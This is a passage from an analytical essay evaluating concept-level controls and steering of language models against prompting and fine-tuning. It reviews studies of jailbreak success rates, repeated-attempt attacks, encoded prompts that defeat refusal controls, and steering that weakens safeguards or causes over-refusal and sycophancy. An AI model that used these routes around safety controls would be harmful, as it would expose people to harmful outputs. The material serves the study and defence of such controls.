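A correction is more useful if it works on inputs unlike those used to build it. Yang and colleagues built every control from English examples, then gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some results for the smaller model. The gain is the rise in the overall score, which ranges from 0 to 2, and the loss of relevance is on the same scale.

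| Method | Gain, English | Gain, other languages | Share of gain kept | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.84 | 0.85 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoReFT (trained steering) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 79% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.49 | 68% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
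| Difference between averages | 0.22 | 0.10 | 46% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.07 | 0.04 | – | 0.15 | 0.31 |

A-PSR, the best steering method, kept the same share of its gain as LoRA did. On the larger model, A-PSR kept 96%, prompting 95% and LoRA 94%. The concept usually carried over well to other languages, but for most methods the answers were less relevant to the question than in English.

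Fine-tuning also had large side effects. Full fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's relevance score by about a third of the scale, six times as much as prompting in English. This comparison is rough, because Yang and colleagues had the resources to run full fine-tuning for only 20 concepts, 13 of which were suitable for this test. The training examples probably explain some of the damage. The language model that wrote them was told to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so a model trained on them would learn to go off topic. A team correcting a real fault would choose examples that also demonstrate good answers.

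These results alone give the fourth premise some support. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the English concept score by 1.41 points and LoRA raised it by 0.82, and both lost about the same amount of relevance and fluency. The difference was greater with only 24 labelled answers per concept. A-PSR then improved the larger model's overall score by 0.91 and LoRA improved it by 0.09, although different training settings might have helped LoRA. Prompting, which needs no examples, improved that score by 1.06.

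But A-PSR differs greatly from the procedure that Guide Labs describes, in which an engineer finds a concept in an audit and turns it down. Although A-PSR competes with retraining here and leaves the original weights unchanged, it is itself a kind of training. It learns its direction and gate from example answers, much as LoRA learns its correction to the weights. The autoencoder feature and the difference between averages come closest to using a concept as found in an audit, and they performed far worse than fine-tuning.

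### A correction in half a minute

The strongest result in favour of direct concept edits comes from image classifiers. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) converted trained classifiers into concept bottleneck models. A person could then remove a concept's influence on a class by setting the concept's weight in that class's final sum to zero.

They then trained models on misleading photos. In one case, every training photo of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test photos contained keyboards without cats. Thirty volunteers, mostly people who work on machine learning, each tried to correct nine such models. For each model, the volunteers saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and deleted those that seemed irrelevant. They had no test photos and didn't learn whether their edits had helped until they had finished all nine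 models.

| Correction | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Deleting random concepts | 60.4% |
| Deleting concepts chosen by the volunteers | 71.9% |
| Deleting the best concepts, chosen with test data | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on photos like the test photos | 82.4% |

The volunteers took an average of 34 seconds per model and achieved about half the improvement of fine-tuning. Every volunteer raised average accuracy across the nine models, though only eight volunteers improved every model. The random deletions made the models slightly worse, so the benefit came from the volunteers' judgement about which concepts belonged.

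Fine-tuning worked better, but it used photos of the situation in which the model was failing. A person without such photos can still see that "cat" shouldn't count towards "keyboard". This is the clearest case in which a concept edit, unlike fine-tuning, can use a person's knowledge of what is relevant when there are no examples to train on.

However, the conditions were unusually good for it because each model had five classes, one misleading association and a short list of concepts that directly determined the answer. A language model's answer depends on thousands of concepts over hundreds of tokens, and the list of concepts may not include "recklessness".

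Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a version with a residual like Steerling-8B's. In an experiment where they already knew which concept was misleading, deleting it and rescaling the other weights improved accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without the residual and 5.8 with it. They suggest that information about the deleted concept may have remained in the residual. The volunteers' edits, however, worked almost equally well in both versions.

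### Removing concepts from the prompt

Another way to use concepts is to change the words that reach the model. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, present a method called ConceptX that looks for the word in a prompt with the most influence on the answer. It ignores words such as "the" and runs the model on many versions of the prompt, each with some of the meaningful words missing or replaced. A word's importance is the difference

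$$\phi(c) = \bar{v}_{\text{with } c} - \bar{v}_{\text{without } c}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average similarity between the new answers and a chosen text, such as the original answer. If the similarity averages 0.8 when "explosive" is present and 0.3 when it is missing, the word's importance is 0.5.

ConceptX works well as an audit of the input. In one test, "You are a woman." or "You are a man." was added to neutral instructions to prompt stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases for all three models tested, while an older method that scores every token did so in fewer than 10%.

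ConceptX was less impressive as a defence. The researchers took 1,113 prompts designed to make Mistral-7B-Instruct give harmful answers and deleted the word that ConceptX ranked highest in each. The attack success rate fell from 46.3% to 24.2%, compared with 38.3% when they deleted a random word. But deleting the word GPT-4o mini chose lowered it to 23.3%, and adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered it to 22.3%.

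Amara and colleagues prefer their method because it identifies the word responsible and doesn't depend on another model's judgement. These are reasonable advantages for an auditor, but for a user, deleting a word is a crude correction because the model then answers a different question. Deleting "drug" from a question about drug interactions, for example, may produce a safe but useless answer. The method changes the model's hidden states only by changing the prompt, so it isn't a concept control in the sense used for Steerling-8B.

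### Using concepts to guide fine-tuning

The comparisons so far treat concept control and retraining as alternatives, but a developer can also use a concept to influence what a model learns during fine-tuning. One such method uses persona vectors, the directions for character traits. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and takes it away afterwards:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \quad \text{during training}, \qquad h' = h \quad \text{afterwards}$$

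Adding a vector that strengthens a trait during training can prevent the model from acquiring that trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that with the vector added, the model does not need to move in that direction to fit the training data.

Suppose a single number measures how malicious the model is. The number is now 1, and the training examples are easiest to predict when it is 4, so ordinary fine-tuning would raise it by 3. If the developer uses a vector to add 3 during training, the model already fits the examples in this respect, and training has no reason to change the number. It returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds only 2, training adds 1 more, and the model ends at 2 after the vector is removed. If the developer adds 5, training subtracts 2, and the model ends at −1. Real models have many directions that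 can produce malice, so the result will be less exact.

During training, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) adds the vector for a trait such as "evil" at every token in an intermediate layer, usually at a strength of 2. The trained model then runs without steering, which avoids the loss of coherence that strong steering can cause.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from a model's hidden states during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without relying on it. If a model is learning to match people to jobs, for example, removing the concept of gender should make it learn from their qualifications instead.

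Prompting is also an alternative to these methods. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares both with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. The comparison covers nine set-ups and scores the wanted and unwanted traits separately. If it measured only the unwanted trait, a method that stopped the model from learning anything would look like perfect protection.

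Developers can also use ordinary training data instead of concept controls. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies how to prevent fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples from making a model malicious in general. Mixing in safety examples reduced the malice, but adding more randomly chosen examples made the text less coherent. Carefully selected examples worked consistently with as little as 5% extra data, and the model still learned the narrow task. Several methods that restrict how far training can change the model were very sensitive to their settings. A developer who can get suitable safety examples may not need to find a concept first.

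### The study of hospital notes

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, August 2026) is the most detailed test of concept-guided fine-tuning. It trained models to predict from a hospital's discharge notes whether a patient who had been in intensive care would die within 30 days of leaving. Fewer than 4% of the 49,832 notes belonged to patients who died. The worry was that a model might rely on a note's format, such as line breaks or the placeholders that hide names, because busy or worried doctors may write differently.

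The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of two medical language models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite label each feature three times. They selected a feature for removal only if Gemini labelled it all three times as a formatting or anonymisation artefact with no relation to mortality. About half of the features labelled as artefacts at least once met this criterion. The researchers then removed the selected features from the hidden state at one layer.

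Fine-tuning changed only the layers after this point, so those layers learned to make predictions without the artefacts. The suppression also stays on when the finished model runs.

At a fixed cutoff for predicting death, models with suppressed artefacts had higher F1 scores than ordinary fine-tuned models in all eight main comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. In one comparison, the score rose from 0.176 to 0.279. But much of the improvement came from better-calibrated probabilities, and choosing a suitable cutoff has much the same effect. When each model used the cutoff that had worked best on separate data, the scores in that comparison were 0.329 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.341 with artefacts suppressed. Two of the eight models with suppressed artefacts then scored below ordinary fine-tuning, and none of the other six scored significantly above it.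 A measure that covers all possible cutoffs and suits rare outcomes also showed no significant improvement.

Simpler preprocessing sometimes worked as well as suppressing features. In one setting, deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before fine-tuning gave an F1 score of 0.304, the same as suppressing the corresponding features with one type of autoencoder. Deletion did worse in other settings, and it can't remove an artefact that nobody can see in the text.

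Stronger evidence shows that the choice of concepts mattered. Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artefact features improved the predictions, while blocking the mortality-related ones made them worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from disturbing the model during training.

The audit that came with the model also reveals problems. In one version, the feature that pushed predictions most strongly towards death represented a "soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is usually a reassuring finding. Another feature that pushed predictions towards death represented patients whose condition had improved. These may be further shortcuts that the artefact labels missed. One feature that the paper's summary lists as a worsening of chronic lung disease was active on a warning about fever and worsening pain, so it detects more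 than its medical code covers. Clinicians hadn't checked the labels.

Mu and Chen wanted models that would keep working in new settings, but all their notes came from one hospital. A second test used older notes from the same hospital, and the autoencoders had already trained on notes from that collection. It is still unknown whether the method helps at other hospitals, where the templates and placeholders differ.

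### Whether guiding retraining is the stronger use

Using concepts during training probably works better than turning them down afterwards. Training lets the rest of the model adapt to the change, which is why Guide Labs had to include steering in Steerling-8B's training. As in any retraining, the examples can also show the model what should stay the same. And a developer who applies a persona vector during training doesn't have to keep steering the model after release.

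There is not yet enough evidence to show that these advantages are large. In the hospital study, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were modest and uneven, and a small amount of well-chosen data can prevent at least one kind of fault without using concepts. A developer also has to know which trait to prevent before training starts. OpenAI could have tried a sycophancy vector on the GPT-4o update, but it recognised the problem only after the release. The sycophancy also came from reinforcement learning, whereas these methods have mostly been tested on supervised fine-tuning.

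Using concepts to guide retraining is probably better than using them as controls when a team is about to retrain a model anyway and already suspects what could go wrong. Retraining is slower and harder to reverse than a concept control, so this approach does little for a company whose faulty model is already in public use. Such a company should try a prompt first. A concept control is worth testing if the prompt fails, or if people can recognise the wrong concept but have no examples of the right behaviour.

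## What the named concepts leave out

An engineer can correct a fault by turning down a concept only if the model has a concept that fits the fault. The fifth premise of the argument for concept controls is that the concepts cover the faults that matter, including faults that nobody listed when choosing the concepts. Coverage can mean three things here. Score coverage is the share of an output's score that passes through concepts of any kind. Named coverage is the share of the score that passes through concepts with reliable names. Fault coverage is the share of real faults that an engineer could correct by changing a concept without doing much other damage.

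The premise is about fault coverage, but none of the four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues report measures it. Guide Labs has measured score coverage and has some evidence about the names.

### How much of a score passes through concepts

Madsen and colleagues call their measure of score coverage "concept contribution". Let $K$, $U$ and $R$ be the absolute values of what the known concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual each add to a token's logit. The concept contribution is then

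$$\frac{K + U}{K + U + R}$$

Averaged over predictions on text that the model did not train on, Steerling-8B scored 0.851 after its main training run, 0.876 after the second run and 0.893 after instruction tuning.

The formula treats known and discovered concepts alike, so two models can get the same result in very different ways. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Known | Discovered | Residual | Concept contribution | Known concepts' share |
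|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.876 | 80% |
| Model B | 0.20 | 4.18 | 0.62 | 0.876 | 4% |

In model B, almost everything passes through concepts that nobody named in advance. None of the three figures for Steerling-8B shows which model it resembles more. Because the weights are public, an auditor can compute the split for any output and should do so before relying on the overall figure.

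Because the formula uses absolute values, it also counts contributions that cancel out. Suppose the known concepts add 3 to a token's logit, the discovered concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 6/7, or 0.86, even though the final logit of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

### Why the model keeps a residual

A model without a residual has a concept contribution of 1.0 whatever it has learned, because only its concepts can contribute. Guide Labs trained such a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone and compared it with one that kept the residual. Madsen and colleagues report that its prediction loss was worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible of four endings, it levelled off at about 31%, against 36% with the residual. Guessing would score 25%, so the model without a residual beat chance by only about half as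 much.

This is surprising because Ismail and colleagues at the company found in December 2025 that models without a residual learned almost as well as ordinary ones. The difference may be that the newer models build all their discovered directions from the same 256, while the 2025 design gave each concept its own learned direction. With shared directions, the sum of the active discovered concepts can cover only 256 of the 2,304 dimensions of the test model's hidden state, however many concepts are active. In a separate small-scale test, sharing directions lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 with no loss of capability, so score coverage depends partly on how much memory a developer is willing to use.

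Removing the residual from a finished model seems to do much less harm. When Guide Labs did this to Steerling-8B in February 2026, it found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks and concluded that most of the model's predictive signal goes through concepts. The result is reasonable evidence for those tasks, but training had prepared the model for the removal by randomly blanking out part of the residual. Many standard benchmarks also only test the choice among a few given answers, and recalling a rare fact or writing a long answer may depend more on the residual.

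Keeping the residual was probably the right decision. Without it, the discovered concepts would have had to account for everything the known concepts missed, which would have made score coverage perfect without necessarily improving named coverage.

### Naming concepts after training

Unlike known concepts, which have names before training starts, discovered concepts have to be named afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a simple method that multiplies a concept's direction by every token's output weights and lists the tokens with the highest results. If those tokens share a recognisable theme, the theme becomes the concept's name. For example, a list with "colour", "favourite" and "organise" at the top would suggest British spelling.

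The company found concepts for the word "you" in six languages, numbers written out as words, typing errors and broken Unicode (garbled characters). Nobody had asked for these, and they are not topics, so the discovered concepts include something that Atlas's list lacks.

However, this method can name a concept only if the concept makes characteristic words more likely. A concept that made the model sound more certain, or more willing to accept a user's assumptions, might make thousands of ordinary words slightly more likely, so its top tokens could look like noise even if it clearly affected behaviour. Flattery and recklessness may well work this way, so the concepts an engineer most needs to correct them could be the hardest to name.

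Guide Labs also compared the quality of known and discovered concepts. Known concepts centred around 0.35 to 0.45 on a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, and discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30, with considerable overlap. A language model rated each concept's top tokens and label from 0 to 10, giving both groups about 7 to 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness. These ratings show that the labels suit the tokens, but not that the labels describe when the concepts are active.

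The language model also gave both groups low controversy ratings, mostly between 0 and 2. The company presents this as reassuring because neither group captures sensitive topics disproportionately. The low ratings may also mean that few concepts deal with the sensitive subjects that tend to produce harmful answers.

### How reliable the names are

The human study of Atlas's library is the best evidence about the names of known concepts. Annotators recognised an idea in 55% of their responses, and they rated Atlas's names above names written by other people. They judged each concept from a list of words, which Madsen and colleagues ranked by lift:

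$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word's lift is its frequency in passages about the concept divided by its frequency in all text. If "odometer" is one word in 1,000 in passages about used cars and one in 100,000 in all text, its lift is 100.

Guide Labs sampled ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest, so the 55% figure is not an estimate for the whole library. Science made up 10% of the sample but 38% of the library. Annotators agreed unanimously on only 53% of the concepts when judging whether the words formed a coherent idea. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in expertise, because a list of algebra terms can look like noise to someone who has never studied algebra.

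The comparison of names covered only 34 concepts, none of which were discovered concepts. Atlas's names beat the human ones by about 0.5 points when the word list was moderately or highly coherent, and by 0.22 when it wasn't. This suggests the names describe real patterns in the text, since a model that just invented plausible names should have had a similar advantage on every list. Still, Madsen and colleagues say the study supports the naming procedure but doesn't validate each concept.

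Guide Labs separately checks whether the names fit the trained model, using a 1-to-5 rating of how well a concept's strongest tokens match its name. A 3 means some tokens fit but many are off topic, and a 4 means most fit. Steerling-8B averaged 3.73 after the main run, 3.77 after the second and 3.81 after instruction tuning.

An average of 3.8 could mean that 80% of the concepts scored 4 and the rest scored 3, or that 70% scored 5 and 30% scored 1, in which case nearly a third of the names would be useless. The same Mistral model both named the concepts and rated them, so it may favour associations that it would make itself.

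A small-scale test shows that concept names can stop fitting without an obvious change in a model's performance. When Guide Labs completely phased out the practice of replacing the model's own concept estimates with Atlas's labels, the rating stalled near 2.6 instead of climbing to about 3.7, while the capability measures hardly changed. An auditor therefore has to check the names directly, even if the model does well on benchmarks.

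### One person's phone number

Suppose a model recites a private person's phone number, which appeared on a few web pages in its training text. An audit would probably find that the concept "phone numbers" contributed to the digits. Nguyen describes an intervention that removes a concept's entire contribution before it influences the text. If an operator did this to "phone numbers", the model might also stop giving the numbers of hospitals and crisis lines.

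A concept specific to this number would be better, but Steerling-8B is unlikely to have one. Atlas merges similar tags, and only about 1 million of its 14 million distinct tags appeared more than 15 times, so a number found on only a handful of pages would not get its own label.

Even if the model had formed such a concept by itself, suppressing it could also suppress the same digits in other contexts. Steerling-8B's one-sided rule subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit wherever that token might come next, so it can't take the order of tokens into account. The digits in 555 0142 also occur in prices, dates and other phone numbers, and only their order makes this number private. Removing the concept's contribution only where it was active would avoid the problem, provided it was active for nothing else.

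As a stopgap, the operator could suppress "phone numbers" only in conversations that mention the person, though the model would then also withhold her employer's number. This requires a rule that detects her name, and a rule that checks the output for her number would be simpler. That rule should also recognise the number with different spacing or with the digits written as words.

For a lasting repair, the developer can delete the number from the training text before training the next model. Searching for similar passages is a poor way to find the number, because phone listings look much alike. OLMoTrace, which Madsen and colleagues mention, would work better because it finds exact matches between an output and the training text.

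### A false answer in neutral words

Now suppose that someone asks when a bridge opened, and the model says 1932 when the right answer is 1937. The sentence is otherwise unremarkable. The active concepts might be bridges, history and dates, all of which belong in a correct answer too. With invented numbers, the logits could look like this:

| Token | Known | Discovered | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
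|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (wrong) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 0.87 |
| 1937 (right) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.98 |

The named concepts account for most of both years' scores but favour neither year. The wrong year leads only because of the residual. If "bridges" raises both years equally, suppressing it leaves the gap between them at 0.5. Suppressing any combination of such topics wouldn't help either, because the topics are the same whether the answer is true or false.

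Atlas can't reliably supply a finer concept such as "false statements", because its labelling model describes what is in a passage. Labelling a wrong date as false would also require the correct date.

The language model may still have formed a variable that tracks whether a statement agrees with what it has learned, which could be useful as a warning. Basu and colleagues tested a truthfulness vector based on a related idea, and at its best it corrected only 24% of Qwen's missed hazards. If the model never learned when the bridge opened, changing its concepts can't supply the year. Letting the model look up a reliable source would help in either case, and a signal of uncertainty could help determine when it should.

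### A harmful plan made of harmless parts

The hardest case is a harmful answer in which every concept is harmless on its own. For example, a man might ask for help finding a former partner who moved away to escape him. The model's plan could draw on property records, school timetables and advice about chatting with neighbours. An audit like the one Guide Labs proposes would list concepts that house buyers and parents need every day.

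Suppressing several concepts at once can't target only their combination, because the effects add up. Suppose an operator wants to lower a token's logit by 4 when "property records" and "school timetables" occur together, but leave it unchanged when only one occurs. Each concept's suppression strength must then be 0, so the total for the combination is also 0. Removing each concept's contribution only where it is active has the same problem.

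A finer concept, such as "locating someone who doesn't want to be found", would help if the model could detect the purpose of the request. Someone would have to think of that concept before training, or the model would have to learn it on its own and someone would have to identify it afterwards.

Combinations are more useful for detecting such a plan than for suppressing it. An operator could flag any conversation in which all three concepts are active. But a family planning a move could easily trigger the flag, because the concepts are far from independent. If they were independent and each occurred in 2% of conversations, all three would occur together in only one in 125,000.

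To set the rule well, the operator would need examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and not needing such examples is one of the main attractions of concept controls. An operator who had them would probably do better to train a classifier on whole conversations or train the model itself to refuse. Either could learn to respond to the user's purpose, which a list of topics leaves out.

### Whether larger libraries would close the gap

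Madsen and colleagues present their library as a first attempt and acknowledge that it mostly describes the content of documents. They expect future libraries to be hierarchical and adaptive, want people to be able to extend them, and hope to reach millions of concepts. Meanwhile, discovered concepts can represent patterns that nobody thought to list, as happened with spelling and typing errors.

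They also point to their scaling experiments, in which the small models with concepts improved as they received more compute. The models detected known concepts better, separated them better from the discovered ones and passed more of each score through concepts, and the concepts' names fit better. This trend is fairly new; in 2025, Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection stayed flat across model sizes.

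It is unclear how far score coverage would keep rising. Madsen and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to the diffusion models. The first uses compute alone and approaches a concept contribution of 1.0. It predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B, which reached 0.876. The second considers model size and training tokens separately and fits the small models much better. It predicted 0.844 and levels off at 0.864, which Steerling-8B has already passed, so neither curve is a dependable guide.

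The ratings of the names are just as uncertain. The compute-only curve levels off at 3.92 out of 5, and the other curve at 5. Madsen and colleagues caution that several of these limits are only bounds on the true plateau. The experiments support some improvement with scale, but they don't show that score coverage or named coverage would become complete.

Every model in these experiments had the same 33,732 known concepts, so the results can't show what effect a larger library would have. In one small-scale test, Guide Labs found no measurable gain from having five discovered concepts for every known concept instead of three. But that test measured capability, score coverage and the names of known concepts, so it could have missed an improvement in fault coverage.

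A larger library would also contain a higher proportion of rare concepts, for which there is less training text. Rarer concepts already tended not to respond to steering after Steerling-8B's main run.

Researchers have tried to determine when a list of concepts is complete, though for a much narrower task. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a text classifier and add concepts in order of importance. A temporary residual handles whatever the concepts miss, and they measure its share of the decision:

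$$I_r = \frac{|w^\top h|}{|w^\top h| + \sum_j |a_j|\,|c_j|}$$

Here $h$ is the classifier's hidden state, $w$ holds the residual's weights for a given answer, and $a_j$ is the weight of concept $j$, whose value is $c_j$. Concepts are added until the average share stops falling, and then the residual is removed.

Between 9 and 16 concepts were enough to meet this rule on each of four datasets. Accuracy at sorting news by topic stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary classifier's, but on medical abstracts it was 2.5 to 5.2 points lower, even though the procedure had judged the list complete. The residual's share can stop falling either because nothing is missing or because the missing concepts aren't among the candidates. A list of concepts can also be complete for a classifier's one fixed question, but people can ask a language model anything.

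To measure fault coverage, an auditor would have to start with a sample of faults. The auditor could collect 100 faults from complaints and incident reports without looking at the concept list, then count how many an engineer could correct using the concepts, with the model still passing tests for side effects. If the engineer corrected 60, the true share of correctable faults could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%.

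The faults researchers have already studied suggest the result would be mixed. ChatGPT's goblins should be an easy case, because mythical creatures are a topic and the metaphors use characteristic words. The hazards Steerling-8B missed in the clinical study look much harder, because no known concept clearly separated them from the hazards it caught. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for unwanted subjects and recognisable writing styles, but there is little reason yet to believe it for faults of judgement, truth or purpose.

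## Changed inputs, hostile users and copied weights

The sixth premise is that a correction holds on untested inputs, including those from people trying to defeat it. How much this matters depends on the fault. Hardly anyone would try hard to get goblins back into ChatGPT's metaphors, but people who want instructions for a weapon will rephrase a refused request. If the weights are public, they can also run the model without the correction.

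### One attempt and many attempts

Let $p(x)$ be the chance that input $x$ gets a harmful answer. An attack success rate is the average of these chances over the $n$ prompts in a test, while a determined user looks for the worst case among all the inputs $X$ that the model accepts:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i), \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{x \in X}\, p(x)$$

Testers can estimate a model's average behavior from a sample of inputs. They can only show that its worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure they found, because an untested input may cause a worse one. The average is a reasonable guide to how often ordinary users will hit a fault by accident, but a hostile user needs only one input that causes it.

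A hostile user may get past a control just by trying repeatedly. The controls that Guide Labs tested cut Steerling-8B's attack success rate from 80% to 29%. If every attempt independently has a 29% chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.71^k$. The table compares this with the uncontrolled model and with a hypothetical control that fails 1% of the time.

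| Attempts | No control (80%) | Concept control (29%) | Imaginary control (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 29% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | over 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99% | 97% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

On these assumptions, five attempts on the controlled model are about as likely to succeed as one attempt on the uncontrolled model.

But attempts may not be independent. The 29% is an average over prompts. In the extreme case, 29% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, so repeating a refused prompt would achieve nothing. A user who learns from each refusal, however, can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. A company that hosts the model can also block an account after several refusals. We can't tell from a single success rate which of these effects is strongest, so Guide Labs would have to report what happens when the same person keeps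 trying.

### Steering at a fixed strength

Inputs also change when users aren't hostile. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering still works after such changes when engineers can't readjust it. They used separate data to choose one steering strength for each method and model, then kept it for every test. This is realistic because an operator doesn't know in advance how the next user will phrase a question.

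The questions were multiple choice, and the main score was the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the intended behaviour. Each control had to pass three gates:

- Control: the probability of the intended answer had to reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy had to rise by at least 5 percentage points, and the effect could vary only slightly between questions.
- Preserved ability: average accuracy on four general tests could fall by no more than 2 points.
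- Robustness: the control had to keep at least 80% of that probability in every changed condition.

The benchmark covers four steering methods, six models and eight behaviours. Ding and colleagues tested all the changed conditions on only one behaviour, refusal, with two methods on four models. One method used the difference between averages, and the other used a direction from a linear probe.

| Model | Direction from | Intended answer, before and after steering | Change in general accuracy | Lowest share kept |
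|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Averages | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 points | 66% |
| Llama-2 7B | Probe | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.3 points | 66% |
| Llama-2 13B | Averages | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.5 points | 64% |
| Llama-2 13B | Probe | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 points | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Averages | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.8 points | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Probe | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.3 points | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | Averages | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.3 points | 83% |
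| Gemma 7B | Probe | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.3 points | 72% |

None of the eight passed the first of the three gates. That gate is hard to pass for models that already behave fairly well. Llama-2 7B, for example, started at 0.65 and needed to reach 0.80. All four controls built from averages preserved general ability, and one of them also passed the robustness gate.

The effect mostly held under mild changes. The controls scored 92% to 117% of their original score when the researchers relabelled the answer options, gave the model a role to play or built the control from a tenth of the examples, and 85% to 103% when the questions were in Chinese. Instructions to take a particular stance lowered scores more, to as low as 77% of the original. On a separate set of questions about hallucination, such instructions cut the score of the probe-based control on Llama-2 7B from 0.83 to 0.55, below the 0.59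 the model scored without steering. When the questions were encoded, all eight refusal controls scored between 0.46 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing between two options.

However, Ding and colleagues give no scores for the unsteered models in the changed conditions. A model that can't read an encoded question will guess with or without steering, so the drop to chance may be weak evidence about the control. A role that makes a model more cautious even without steering would also make the control look robust.

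The robustness score also favours weak controls. Gemma's control, the only one to pass, fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on encoded questions, keeping 83% of its original score. Llama-2 7B's fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping only 66%, although it ended slightly higher than Gemma's. On two-option questions, any control that starts at 0.625 or below can reach the 80% pass mark by guessing, since $0.5 / 0.625$ is 80%. Gemma's pass therefore reflects its low starting score.

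The better-supported finding is that modest rewording does little harm to these controls, at least when the model only has to pick an answer. Yang and colleagues scored written answers and also found that the intended effect often carried over to other languages, though side effects grew.

### Controls that weaken other safeguards

A control that works reliably on changed inputs can still make a model easier to misuse if it weakens another safeguard. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters along traits such as openness and sycophancy, then sent them harmful requests. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points for plainly worded requests and much larger when the requests included simple, well-known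 tricks.

A trait's effect on safety was hard to predict from its name. One control that made a model more resistant also made it refuse many more harmless requests.

In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) report both averages and worst cases. They steered three models along three traits and tested each under seven kinds of harmful prompting. In each cell below, the first figure is the average attack success rate and the second is the highest for any combination of trait and prompting.

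| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Ordinary steering | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Simple repair | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Optimised repair | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

An operator who saw only Llama's average of 12.5% would miss a combination that succeeded half the time.

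The simple repair removes the part of the control that overlaps with the model's known direction for refusing. Li and colleagues had already found that this undid only about 11% to 25% of the change in safety. The optimised repair instead learns which direction $r$, of length 1, to remove from the control $v$:

$$v^* = v - (r^\top v)\, r$$

Li and Kasneci trained $r$ to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the steered trait close to its original strength and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The repaired controls kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average, depending on the model. They also resisted three kinds of attack left out of the training. In the worst tested combination, the attack success rate was 4.6 percentage points above the unsteered model's.

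The limits were essential. In one test on Llama, removing both of them lowered the attack success rate slightly but raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 points. Judged only by the number of harmful answers, the version without limits would have looked better, even though it refused too many harmless requests to be useful.

Refusal isn't the only behaviour at risk. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three models across nine areas of safety. They steered one area at a time and measured the change in the others with

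$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j^{\text{steered}} - y_j\right)^2}$$

where $y_j$ is the score on test $j$ of the $m$ tests outside the steered area. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, so a rise of 10 points on one test and a fall of 10 on another give 10 and not 0.

Siu and colleagues found that steering barely changed reasoning but worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. When the researchers deliberately weakened refusals, moral judgement scores fell by up to 26%.

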